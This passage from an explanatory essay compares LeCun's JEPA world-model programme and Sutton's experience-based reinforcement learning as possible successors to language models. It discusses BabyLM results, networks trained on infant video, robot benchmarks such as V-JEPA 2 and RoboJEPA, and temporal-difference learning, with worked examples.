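The second round, in 2024, tested something closer to LeCun's view, because one track let models learn from images as well as text. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) reports that no entry in that track beat the organisers' own baseline models. Captioned images provide much less than a child's experience does, but the result doesn't support the idea that adding visual data is enough. The paper also found that entries trained with more computation tended to score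 higher. In the third round, in 2025, the organisers limited computation and let some models learn from a larger model's feedback. New training objectives and architectures tended to do best.

Commercial developers have had little reason to train models on less text. Knoche notes that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on an equal amount of new text, but that new text has usually been cheaper than extra computation. He expects many further savings in data to require more computation, so they may not make training cheaper.

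### Networks trained through an infant's eyes

Researchers have also trained networks on recordings of what infants see and hear. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong, Wang and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a head-mounted camera that a boy in Australia wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They paired 600,000 frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances, mostly from his parents. The network learned similar internal representations for a frame and the words spoken with it.

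The researchers then gave the network a word and four images, and it had to pick the image that matched. It was right 61.6% of the time across 22 categories, when guessing would have scored 25%. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored 66.7%. When the pictures came from outside the boy's recordings and showed objects on a plain background, the network scored only about 35%.

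The 61 hours were less than half a percent of LeCun's 16,000, so an ordinary network can connect some words with things from very little experience, without built-in knowledge of objects or grammar. The network had the advantage that people had already transcribed the speech and divided it into words, while the boy could pick things up and ask for them.

In *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025), Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues looked inside the same network and found units that responded to particular kinds of object whose names were not in its vocabulary. Like infants, the network had learned to tell some things apart by sight before it had words for them.

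Networks trained on video from a child's perspective improve with more video, but so far they haven't matched those trained on selected pictures. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2024) used 200 hours of video from a single child, without any words. Their best networks averaged 70% of the performance of a strong model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Bria Long and colleagues then released 493 hours from several children in *The BabyView dataset* (2024). Networks trained on more of this video performed better, but still not as well as networks trained on curated data, especially in vision.

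These results raise a problem for LeCun's calculation. If a child's visual stream were as rich a source of knowledge as he describes, one might expect today's networks to gain more from it than from photographs that people chose and labelled. He can reply that the networks have the right data but the wrong learning method. The results are compatible with that, but also with the possibility that much of a child's learning depends on choosing where to look and what to grab.

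### The teenager and the dishwasher

LeCun often adds that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, and that a 10-year-old can clear the table and fill the dishwasher after being shown once. In the Newsweek interview, he said developers have millions of hours of driving data but still have no self-driving cars, so something really big must be missing.

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless cars that carry passengers within mapped service areas. Knoche reports that they have covered about 200 million miles on public roads. But nobody has yet built a Level 5 car, meaning one that can drive itself anywhere a person could. LeCun made this complaint in Seoul in October 2026, according to 凤凰网.

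The twenty-hour figure is also misleading for the teenager, who has spent 16 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. Such prior knowledge helps a lot. Knoche describes a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who changed the graphics of a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise the objects in it. People then needed over 20 minutes to finish the game, up from under 2.

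Patel replies that even with those 16 years included, the teenager has needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla. A rough calculation gives a wider range. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 80,000 hours. At 30 miles an hour, Waymo's 200 million miles would take about 6.7 million hours, or about 80 times as long, and the 10 billion miles that Tesla's customers have driven with its supervised system would take over 4,000 times as long. But Tesla doesn't necessarily train on all of those miles, and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

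Some of the remaining gap may come from hardware. The computer in many Teslas has 16 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each. By Knoche's count, the teenager's brain has over 4,000 times that many synapses. Byrnes doubts that hardware explains the gap. He says no known general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive from 30 hours of practice. Knoche agrees that some ideas are missing. He gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing system that plans with a learned model of its surroundings could learn, from about two years of varied driving, to drive as well as a person.

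The driving example is an odd argument against language models in particular. Waymo and Tesla both train their driving software inside learned simulators that predict how a scene will unfold. These are world models of a sort, though not of the design LeCun prefers. If the cars still need far more experience than a teenager, the inefficiency isn't limited to systems trained on text.

The household robot is a better example for LeCun. Patel points out that a person can learn to operate a robot arm by remote control within hours, so the hardware can do much more than current software makes it do. Even millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not produced a robot that can be trusted with complex, open-ended chores. But in 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot system, π0.5, that could put dishes in a sink and make a bed in homes it had not trained in, though it made frequent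 mistakes. Its training included about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots, and it started from a model pretrained on images and language. If LeCun were right that language models lead away from physical intelligence, one would not expect them to be such a useful starting point.

### Inefficient learning and general intelligence

Current models learn language and driving from far more data than people do. Concluding from this that they cannot reach general intelligence requires a further argument.

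*AI Learning Efficiency* argues that the capacity to learn is part of the definition of intelligence, so a system that learns badly can only be narrowly intelligent. Chollet's measure of intelligence leads to a similar conclusion. But models also learn after training. Knoche notes that a leading LLM will often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example, or use new software correctly after reading its documentation once. That is efficient learning, although the model normally retains none of it after the session.

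If general intelligence is defined only by what a system can do, inefficient training is mainly an expense. Patel compares an LLM to someone who has to read every public repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would train a person that way, but a company can train such a model once and then run it in billions of sessions. Patel has doubts about jobs in which unfamiliar problems come up every day, because nobody can collect the training data in advance. Even after pretraining, each new skill takes hundreds of human experts to prepare examples and marking schemes. He would bet on more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026.

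The gap is also weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. Byrnes thinks it points to a much better algorithm. If somebody discovers it, a single gaming graphics card could be enough to train a human-level AI. Knoche contrasts this with the view of Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, who takes the gap to mean that AGI is far off, because nobody knows how to close it.

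## World models as the successor LeCun predicts

LeCun (2022) proposed a machine that would learn how the world works mostly by watching it, and then use that knowledge to plan. He made the proposal in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, five months before the release of ChatGPT. He called the text a position paper and wrote that almost all of its ideas had appeared elsewhere. His contribution was to combine them around a world model, a learned predictor of how a situation will change, especially after a given action.

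People now use the term "world model" for several different kinds of system. Fei-Fei Li, whose company World Labs generates three-dimensional scenes, calls it "one of the most important and most overloaded terms in AI today" (O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*). Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, complains that it has come to stand for everything current AI lacks (蒋, 2026, *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*). Under LeCun's fairly strict definition, a world model must let an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", so a program that makes realistic video qualifies only if it can also show what would happen if the agent did something else.

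### The design from 2022

LeCun divided his machine into six modules:

- Perception turns sensor readings into an estimate of the current state of the world.
- The world model predicts the states that would follow from a proposed series of actions, and fills in what the sensors missed.
- The cost module gives any state, present or predicted, a single number that LeCun calls its energy. Lower is better. Designers fix one part of it, the intrinsic cost, in advance, and it might cover damage, hunger or curiosity. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic costs.
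- The actor proposes series of actions and searches for the one with the lowest predicted cost.
- Short-term memory holds past, present and predicted states along with their costs.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

Every module is differentiable, so a program can calculate how a small change in one module's output would change the final cost. The actor can use this calculation to improve a plan step by step, the way training improves a network's parameters. The machine then carries out the first action, observes again and makes a new plan. Engineers have used this method, called model-predictive control, since the 1950s. LeCun wants the machine to learn the predictive model from observation, instead of having engineers write it.

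LeCun told Manyika that a pure language model does no such search. He accepted that in some systems a language model writes many candidate answers and a second network picks the best. But in his view, these systems don't predict the state of the world that each candidate would bring about. He also claims that the fixed costs would make his proposed machine safe, though that is a separate question from whether it would work.

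### Predicting a description instead of a picture

A language model can give every possible next token a probability, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. Much of a frame is also unpredictable, such as the ripples on a pond or the exact position of each leaf in the wind. In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun compares the problem to the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas from its temperature, volume and quantity while ignoring the position of every molecule. He argues that intelligence depends on finding descriptions like this, which leave out the unpredictable details.

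His joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is a way to train a network to find them. Call the present observation $x$ and the later one $y$. An encoder turns $x$ into a list of numbers, $s_x$, and a second encoder turns $y$ into $s_y$. A predictor takes $s_x$ and outputs its estimate of $s_y$. The training program measures the distance between the estimate and the real $s_y$, then adjusts the networks to reduce it. In the notation of the 2022 paper, the energy is

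$$E(x,y,z) = D\big(s_y,\ \text{Pred}(s_x, z)\big)$$

where $D$ is the distance and $z$ holds whatever the present doesn't settle. LeCun's example is a car approaching a fork in the road. The encodings might record the car's position and speed but leave out the trees, while $z$ is 0 if the car goes left and 1 if it goes right. The system tries each value of $z$ and keeps the lowest energy. Both futures then get a low energy, whereas a network limited to one prediction might average them into a car that drives between the two roads.

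### Collapse and how to prevent it

The encoders can minimize this loss without learning anything useful by turning every picture into the same list of numbers. The predictor then only has to repeat that list, and the distance is always zero. Researchers call this representational collapse. A simple network that predicts pixels can't collapse in this way, because its target is the real frame, which no encoder can change.

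One remedy is contrastive training, which also feeds in mismatched pairs of observations and trains the network to give them a high energy. LeCun argues against it because the number of mismatched pairs needed could grow exponentially with the length of the encoding. He prefers to add a penalty for encodings that carry little information. A method called VICReg, for example, pushes each number in an encoding to vary from picture to picture and not to duplicate the other numbers. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, use a newer penalty called SIGReg:

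$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|F(s_{\le t},a_{\le t})-s_{t+1}\big\|_2^2+\lambda\,\text{SIGReg}(S)$$

The first term is the prediction error, where $F$ is the predictor, $s_t$ is the encoding at time $t$, and $a_t$ is the action the robot took. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, is small when the set of encodings $S$ spreads out evenly in all directions like a normal distribution, and large when every encoding is the same.

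Preventing total collapse does not guarantee a useful encoding. When Zhang and colleagues trained a network on recordings of robot arms in many different rooms, it encoded the room but not the arm. A room stays the same throughout a clip, so it is easy to predict, and it differs between clips, so encoding it is enough to avoid total collapse. Plans made with this network worked no better than leaving the arm still. The researchers solved the problem by adding a loss term that measures how well a small network can infer the robot's action from two successive encodings. Their result shows a weakness in LeCun's principle, because the easiest thing to predict may have nothing to do with the task.

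### A robot arm and a cup

Suppose a robot arm is holding a cup, and the encoder reduces each camera image to two numbers, the cup's position along the table and its height, both in centimetres. Real encodings are far longer. The cup starts at (10, 0), and the arm moves it 5 cm to the right and 2 cm up. The predictor outputs (14, 2), but the encoder turns the next image into (15, 2). The distance between them is $|14-15|+|2-2|=1$, and training adjusts the parameters to make it smaller.

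After training, somebody shows the robot a photograph of the cup at (20, 0). The planning program then looks for the actions whose predicted result comes closest to the encoding of that photograph:

$$a^{*}=\arg\min_{a_1,\dots,a_H}\big\|\hat{s}_{H}(a_1,\dots,a_H)-s_{\text{goal}}\big\|_1$$

Here $H$ is the number of actions in the plan and $\hat{s}_H$ is the predicted encoding after the last action. The example now adds a book on the tabletop, which stops a cup sliding to the right at 14 cm. The table lists three possible plans starting from (10, 0).

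| First action | Second action | Predicted result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide right 5 cm | Slide right 5 cm | (14, 0), against the book | 6 |
| Move right 5 cm and up 5 cm | Move right 5 cm and down 5 cm | (19, 0) | 1 |
| Lift 5 cm | Stay still | (10, 5) | 15 |

The second plan scores best. The robot carries out only that plan's first action, then takes a new picture and searches again, so a one-centimetre prediction error does little harm.

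A program that looked only one action ahead would choose to slide the cup right, because that gives (14, 0), at a cost of 6, while moving it right and up gives (15, 5), at a cost of 10. The robot would slide the cup into the book and stay there. Researchers call such tasks non-greedy, because the right first move brings the robot no closer to the goal. Looking further ahead avoids this but makes the search much larger. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 100 plans of two steps and 10 billion plans of ten.

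### V-JEPA 2 on real robots

The first strong evidence that this works outside a simulator came from Meta in June 2025. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, with LeCun among the co-authors, trained an encoder of up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. The program hid parts of each clip and trained the network to predict their encodings:

$$L=\big\|P(\Delta,E_\theta(x))-\text{sg}\big(E_{\bar\theta}(y)\big)\big\|_1$$

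Here $x$ is the clip with parts missing, $y$ is the full clip, $P$ is the predictor, and $\Delta$ marks the positions of the missing parts. To prevent collapse, the targets come from a second encoder whose parameters, $\bar\theta$, are a running average of the first encoder's. The symbol sg means that training does not adjust the targets to reduce the loss.

The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor of 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with the arm's movements. The recordings were not labeled with the task or whether it had succeeded. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, ran on arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data.

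Assran and colleagues tested two other systems on the same tasks. Octo is a robot controller that learns by imitation. Its developers had trained it on over a million demonstrations, and Assran and colleagues trained it further on the full robot dataset from which their 62 hours came. Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia, served as a world model for the same kind of planning. The percentages for V-JEPA 2-AC and Octo are averages over ten attempts in each laboratory, and those for Cosmos come from one laboratory.

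| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% | – |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% | – |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% | 0% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% | 0% |

Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds even though it evaluated ten times as many candidates. V-JEPA 2-AC therefore evaluated about 500 candidates a second, compared with three for Cosmos. This comparison supports LeCun's argument that predicting pixels wastes computation.

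But the results depended on considerable human help. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers supplied pictures of the robot grasping the object and of the object near its destination, as well as the final goal. The program switched from one picture to the next after a set number of steps. In the cup example, the robot would also get a photograph of the cup held above the book. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

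V-JEPA 2-AC implements only part of the 2022 design. It has perception, a world model and a planner, but its only cost function is the distance to a picture that a person supplies. It has no configurator, critic or intrinsic cost.

Long plans were the main weakness. To look several steps ahead, the predictor takes its own output as its next input, and Assran and colleagues acknowledge that its accuracy falls as errors accumulate. LeCun's objection to language models therefore applies to his own design too. A robot can correct its errors by looking again after every action, just as a coding agent can after an error message. But new observations don't help a planner choose between two long routes before it sets off.

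### Planning at several timescales

To address drift, LeCun's 2022 paper proposed a hierarchy of JEPAs in which the lower levels make detailed predictions over short periods, while the higher levels drop detail and predict further ahead. For years critics could fairly say that nobody had shown this working, but two papers from 2026 weaken that objection.

The first, *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), trained world models at more than one timescale. The model with the coarser timescale predicts intermediate states, and the other finds actions that lead to them, so nobody has to supply extra photographs. Given a single goal photograph, a real robot arm completed a pick-and-place task in 70% of attempts, compared with 0% for V-JEPA 2-AC under the same conditions.

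That system used the same kind of encoding at every timescale. The H-JEPA system of Zhang and colleagues, published in October, learns a separate and more abstract encoding for each level, which is closer to what LeCun had described. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to find its way through a maze using camera images. It succeeded 18% of the time with one level and 73% with three, and planning with three levels took less computation. The higher levels lost the position of the robot's legs but kept its position in the maze, although nobody had specified which mattered. A three-level version with the same encoding throughout did only about half as well.

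The gains were uneven. A fourth level lowered success in the maze to 63%. The three-level version performed poorly at pushing a T-shaped block, probably because the recorded examples were too short to provide enough training clips. The higher levels also discarded little detail in the two tasks that involved handling objects, which is more worrying for LeCun's theory. The abstraction seems to appear when some parts of a scene change much faster than others, as the robot's legs do compared with its position, and handling objects may not involve such a clear difference in speed.

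Zhang and colleagues also compared plans with recordings of real robots, and adding a second level brought the planned path closer to the human operator's. They had not yet run the system on a physical robot. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) warns that in a hierarchy, errors in a high-level subgoal carry down to every level below, and that searching for actions at each level is slow. Its method trains networks to propose plans directly instead of refining every plan through many small adjustments. At the top level, the network chooses each action based on the state the world model has predicted so far, and the program then uses the world model again to pick the best plan.

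Hierarchical planning now works for maze navigation and tabletop tasks. Nobody has shown it working for a job such as cooking dinner, where the machine would have to figure out for itself that it needs to shop first.

### What AMI has published

The H-JEPA paper lists LeCun's company, AMI, among the affiliations of all five authors. AMI's billion-dollar first funding round valued the company at $3.5 billion before the investment, according to IBM, and the backers included Nvidia, Samsung and Toyota Ventures. So far, AMI has released only research on small models. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) noted in October that earlier papers by AMI's staff had mostly listed previous employers, such as Meta.

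H-JEPA builds on LeWorldModel, a single-level model from LeCun, Lucas Maes and collaborators. It has about 15 million parameters, learns directly from pixels using only the prediction error and one penalty against collapse, and plans 48 times as fast as alternatives built on large pretrained encoders, according to French Tech Journal. Other recent work by people connected with AMI applies JEPA to financial data.

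In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, who leads AMI's world model work, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. A young company has good reasons to keep quiet, but the evidence for LeCun's claim that world models will replace language models as the main route to AGI currently comes from short robot tasks and simulations.

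### Robot controllers built on language models

In robotics, the main competitors to world models are vision-language-action models. Developers take a network pretrained on images and text and train it on recordings of people operating robots so that it outputs movements. One example is Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which could make a bed in an unfamiliar home. These models normally map camera images and an instruction directly to a movement, without predicting the result or searching among alternatives. If LeCun is right, they should work badly whenever the situation differs from the recordings.

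*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison. The work comes from Meta, though French Tech Journal treats it as an AMI result. One of its senior authors, Mahmoud Assran, has since joined AMI. The researchers trained JEPA predictors of up to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot, then tested them on a real arm. They also tested π0.5 and π0-FAST, an earlier model from the same family.

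| Model | Form of the goal | Grasp | Lift an object | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | Picture | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| π0.5 | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| π0-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |

π0.5 picked up an object and placed it somewhere in 53% of attempts, so it can grasp and lift despite scoring 5% and 0% on the simpler tasks. Zholus and colleagues suspect that it scored so low on these because verbs such as "lift" were too rare in the robot recordings used to adapt it. They warn that differences in training and in the form of the goal make the comparison with RoboJEPA indirect. The comparison still illustrates an advantage of planning, because RoboJEPA needs no examples of a named task as long as it has a picture of the result. On the longest task, however, RoboJEPA did only half as well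 as π0.5.

RoboJEPA also improves predictably with scale. The researchers fitted the following curve to models of up to 2 billion parameters, and it correctly predicted the errors of the larger ones:

$$L(C)=E+A\,C^{\alpha-\gamma\ln C}$$

$L$ is the prediction error over nine steps, $C$ is the computation used in training, $E$ is the error that extra computation would not remove, and the other letters are fitted constants. By this estimate, the models' error was already close to $E$, so more computation alone would have helped little. Training them on longer runs of their own predictions lowered $E$. In a simulated kitchen where the arm had to reach around an appliance, some small models beat larger ones when trained on two-step predictions. With training on ten-step predictions, success rose with computation, but models below 300 million parameters still left the arm stuck on the wrong side.

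LeCun wrote in the 2022 paper that a world model must be able to represent several possible futures, but RoboJEPA makes a single prediction and has nothing like the variable $z$. This may be adequate for a cup on a table, but it would be a serious limitation around people or other drivers. Planning is also slow, taking several seconds on multiple processors.

Some researchers combine the two approaches. *VLA-JEPA* (2026) adds a JEPA world model to a vision-language-action model and trains it partly on videos of people. It picked up a banana in roughly half of ten attempts, about as often as π0.5. When its first grasp failed, it opened the gripper and tried again, which π0 and π0.5 did not do. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) builds a controller on V-JEPA's encodings. On simulated tabletop tasks, it put a can in a drawer and closed it 86% of the time, compared with 74% for ABot-M0 and 13% for Nvidia's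 GR00T N1.6. But it moved an unfamiliar object from a placemat to a bowl 44% of the time, compared with 66% for ABot-M0 and 58% for GR00T.

On present evidence, JEPA planners do better on short tasks where the goal is given as a picture, and they need relatively little robot data. Controllers built on vision-language models do better at following spoken or written instructions and at longer household jobs, which are closer to what people would want from a general-purpose robot.

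### World models that generate scenes

LeCun told Manyika that cutting video into tokens and predicting the next frames "doesn't work that well". Several companies have nevertheless made considerable progress with models that generate what a viewer would see. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a person can explore for a few minutes. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) takes text, images, video and three-dimensional data, and generates up to a minute of high-resolution video along any camera path the user chooses. It can also reconstruct a real place from a few photographs, which lets developers build a simulator of it for training robots.

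World models that generate video clearly lead in games, film and simulation, where people need to see the result, because JEPA by itself produces no images. LeCun can fairly reply that a minute of convincing video doesn't show that a model accurately predicts the effects of a robot's actions, and the poor results with Cosmos support that point. But Cosmos was an early system, and an agent could practise in a generated world beforehand instead of running a slow search before each movement.

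Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed, already works in this way. It learns a compact model of a game, then trains a controller by reinforcement learning on the situations the model predicts. In 2023 it became the first system to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples, which takes a long series of steps. Dreamer 4 later collected diamonds after learning only from recordings of the game. Unlike V-JEPA 2, Dreamer needs a reward for each task. It shows that a world model can support long chains of actions without being a JEPA.

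### World models inside language models

LeCun's case for a successor assumes that language models don't acquire adequate world models. Predicting text could require one, since a network that kept track of the situation a text describes would make better predictions. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the moves it predicted changed to suit the new position.

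蒋 describes a contrasting study, in which researchers in 2024 trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi journeys. The model gave sensible routes but did very badly when it had to make a detour, which suggests that it had not learned an accurate map. Good predictions under ordinary conditions can thus conceal a poor model of the world. The same test would be worth applying to JEPA systems, because their developers also judge them partly by prediction error on recordings.

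Both experiments used models trained on one narrow kind of data, so neither establishes what a leading model of 2026 has learned. GPT-6 Astra, for example, builds symbolic models of unfamiliar puzzle games as it plays them. These symbolic models meet LeCun's definition of a world model, at least where a few rules describe everything that matters. His argument remains stronger for cloth, liquids and crowded kitchens, because people rarely describe them in enough detail for a network to learn from text how they behave.

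The two kinds of model may also be combined in one system. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model, and the combination set records among systems of its size on several video question-answering tests, although the encoder had learned without any text. Zhang and colleagues want to link the upper levels of H-JEPA to language so that people can state goals in words instead of supplying photographs. If such a system reached AGI, whether the strong or the moderate claim was right would depend on which part did most of the planning.

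## Learning from experience as the successor Sutton predicts

Richard Sutton agrees with LeCun that an intelligent machine needs a world model. But he wants the machine to learn this model from the results of its own actions, and to keep learning for as long as it runs. In his September 2025 interview with Patel, he gave three reasons for thinking that language models are the wrong place to start. A language model predicts what a person would say, not what will happen. It has no goal in the world, because predicting a token changes nothing outside the model. And it doesn't learn from what happens, since an unexpected reply from a user doesn't change its parameters.

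Patel objected that a model will predict how a user is likely to respond if asked. Sutton answered that the model still won't be "surprised by what happens". In his view, a prediction counts only if the system later compares it with the outcome and changes as a result. Pretraining does this with every token, but Sutton regards those tokens as examples of what to say, not as the world's response to something the model did. The distinction is clear for a novel or a forum post but less clear for a log of commands and their output, because the output is what a computer did in response to a command.

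Sutton uses the definition of intelligence given by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI: the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Patel pointed out that language models had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so they seemed to have the goal of solving problems. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but insisted that the physical world is different. Given that concession, his objection about goals applies to pretraining but not to a model that developers have also trained on proofs or software tests. His objection that events don't correct a model during use is much harder to answer.

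The two also disagreed about how people learn. Sutton said that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without any example to copy, and that researchers who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton accepted this but called it a small addition to trial and error. The history of AI so far fits his view poorly. Nobody has built a machine with the all-round competence of a squirrel, yet language models now help to prove famous theorems, so what Sutton calls a "small veneer" can evidently do a lot without animal intelligence beneath it.

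### Two readings of "The Bitter Lesson"

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computation work best. Researchers tend to build human knowledge into their systems because it helps within the span of one project. As computation gets cheaper, simpler methods that use more of it outperform those systems by a large margin. In chess, one of his examples, programs that searched enormous numbers of positions beat programs built around human understanding of the game.

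Developers of language models often cite the essay to support their approach. They apply one general method instead of writing rules of grammar or lists of facts, and it has improved as they added computation. Sutton told Patel that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, and so will reach the limits of the internet. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of his lesson.

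The two sides disagree about what counts as building in human knowledge. The developers mean rules that researchers write by hand, while Sutton also includes text that other people wrote. He has the stronger argument about pretraining alone, because cheaper computation doesn't produce more human text. But developers can follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which the model uses computation to generate new data by attempting problems. This can get around the limited supply of human text, at least where answers can be checked automatically.

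Patel asked why that combination wouldn't work. Sutton said there was no reason in principle, but that starting from human knowledge had always turned out badly in practice, perhaps because researchers get locked into it. Google DeepMind's Go programs are a good example. AlphaGo first learned from human games, while its successor AlphaZero learned only by playing itself and became stronger. DeepMind's AlphaStar is a counterexample. It started by imitating human games and reached the level of the best StarCraft II players in 2019, and its developers found that versions trained without human data were much weaker.

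Go may be unusually easy to learn from scratch. Two programs that move at random will still finish a game and one of them will win, so they have a result to learn from at the start, whereas random commands in StarCraft rarely amount to a strategy. Sutton himself called the bitter lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history", and said it needn't hold for the next 70 years.

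### How Sutton's agent learns

Sutton's alternative is an agent that experiences one continuous stream of sensations, actions and rewards, and learns to act in ways that increase its rewards. Depending on the agent, the reward might be for winning at chess or, for a squirrel, finding nuts, and Sutton would add some reward for understanding the environment better. The agent has four parts. Perception and the world model serve the same purposes as in LeCun's design, the policy chooses an action in each state, and the value function estimates how much reward is still to come.

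An agent that learned only from the final result of a long task would get very little to learn from. Sutton's remedy is temporal-difference learning, which he developed in the 1980s. After each step, the agent computes an error:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $s$ is the state before the step, $s'$ is the state after it, $r$ is any reward received on the way, and $V$ is the value function. The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. If $\delta$ is positive, things are going better than the agent expected. It then raises its estimate for the earlier state by a fraction $\alpha$ of the error, and makes the action it took more likely:

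$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta$$

Suppose a chess program receives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and values its current position at 0.50. After capturing a bishop, it values the new position at 0.70. There is no reward yet, so with $\gamma$ at 0.99 the error is 0 + 0.99 × 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.193. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the value of the first position rises to about 0.519, and the program becomes more likely to make that capture again.

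Now suppose the bishop was bait, and the program values the position after the opponent's reply at only 0.30. The error is 0.99 × 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.403, so the value of the position after the capture falls to about 0.66. The next time the program considers the capture, the error is about 0.134 instead of 0.193. Over many games, the low value of the later position lowers the values of the positions leading to it, until the program stops favoring the capture.

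Sutton told Patel that the same process explains how someone can spend ten years building a company, because each sign of progress raises the expected payoff and reinforces the steps that led to it. But the value function has to be roughly right. A chess program can correct its estimates over millions of games, while most founders see only one or two companies through to the end, so they have to generalize from what they learned elsewhere. Sutton said of generalizing from one state to another that "we don't have any methods that are good at that". He was criticizing deep learning, but the problem applies equally to his own successor paradigm.

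Sutton has a better answer to the worry that reward contains too little information. If an agent works for an hour and then learns only that it passed or failed, it gets at most one bit. But his agent would also train its world model on everything it saw during that hour. This differs from the usual way of applying RL to language models, where the score is often the only thing the model learns from.

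### The "era of experience"

Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, had set out a broader version of this programme in April 2025. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) divides the recent history of AI into periods. RL first mastered games and other simulations with precisely defined rewards, but it didn't carry over to open-ended problems. Training on human data then gave models a much wider range of skills, but they lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. Silver and Sutton expect the next agents to have both. These agents would act over months or years instead of in short conversations, and their rewards would come from measured consequences instead of a person's opinion of an answer.

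For example, a user might ask an agent to improve their fitness. A separate network would turn this request into a reward based on resting heart rate, sleep and steps. The agent would try to increase that reward, and the network would adjust it if the user was unhappy with the results. Silver and Sutton argue that relying only on human ratings limits what an agent can learn, since it can't learn a better strategy if the rater fails to see that it is better.

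They also argue that an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and that one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making hypotheses and testing them. This is a good argument for giving AI systems experiments to run, but it doesn't count against starting from human text, since the physicists who replaced Newton's theory had first learned it from books.

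Real-world experience is also slow to gather. Silver and Sutton's main example of success is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 human proofs in a formal language and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. If each of those 100 million had required a day in a laboratory, they would have taken one laboratory about 274,000 years. Silver and Sutton accept that physical trials would slow progress, and give drug testing as an example.

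The paper is more favorable to language models than Sutton was five months later. It says that the transition may already have begun in language models, that today's technology is a sufficient foundation given the right algorithms, and that an agent can use a language model in its planning. Sutton has since moved further from the paper's position. When he founded a new company in July 2026, he called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026).

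### OaK and the new companies

Sutton's most detailed design is OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a condition for stopping, such as walking to a door and stopping on arrival. In his talk *The Oak Architecture*, Sutton describes five steps by which an agent would keep creating new options. A household robot might go through them like this:

1. It constructs a feature of its situation that seems useful, such as whether the door is open.
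2. It sets itself the subtask of making that feature true.
3. It learns an option that solves the subtask, in this case a series of movements that opens the door.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts where the robot will be afterwards and what reward it will have collected.
5. It plans with that model, treating "open the door" as a single action.

The last step would greatly reduce the computation needed to make long plans. If a robot has ten options to choose from and a job takes three, it has only 1,000 plans to compare, rather than the 10 billion possible with ten single movements. H-JEPA is meant to gain the same advantage by predicting at several timescales. OaK would go further, because the agent would keep inventing new subtasks and build later ones on earlier ones.

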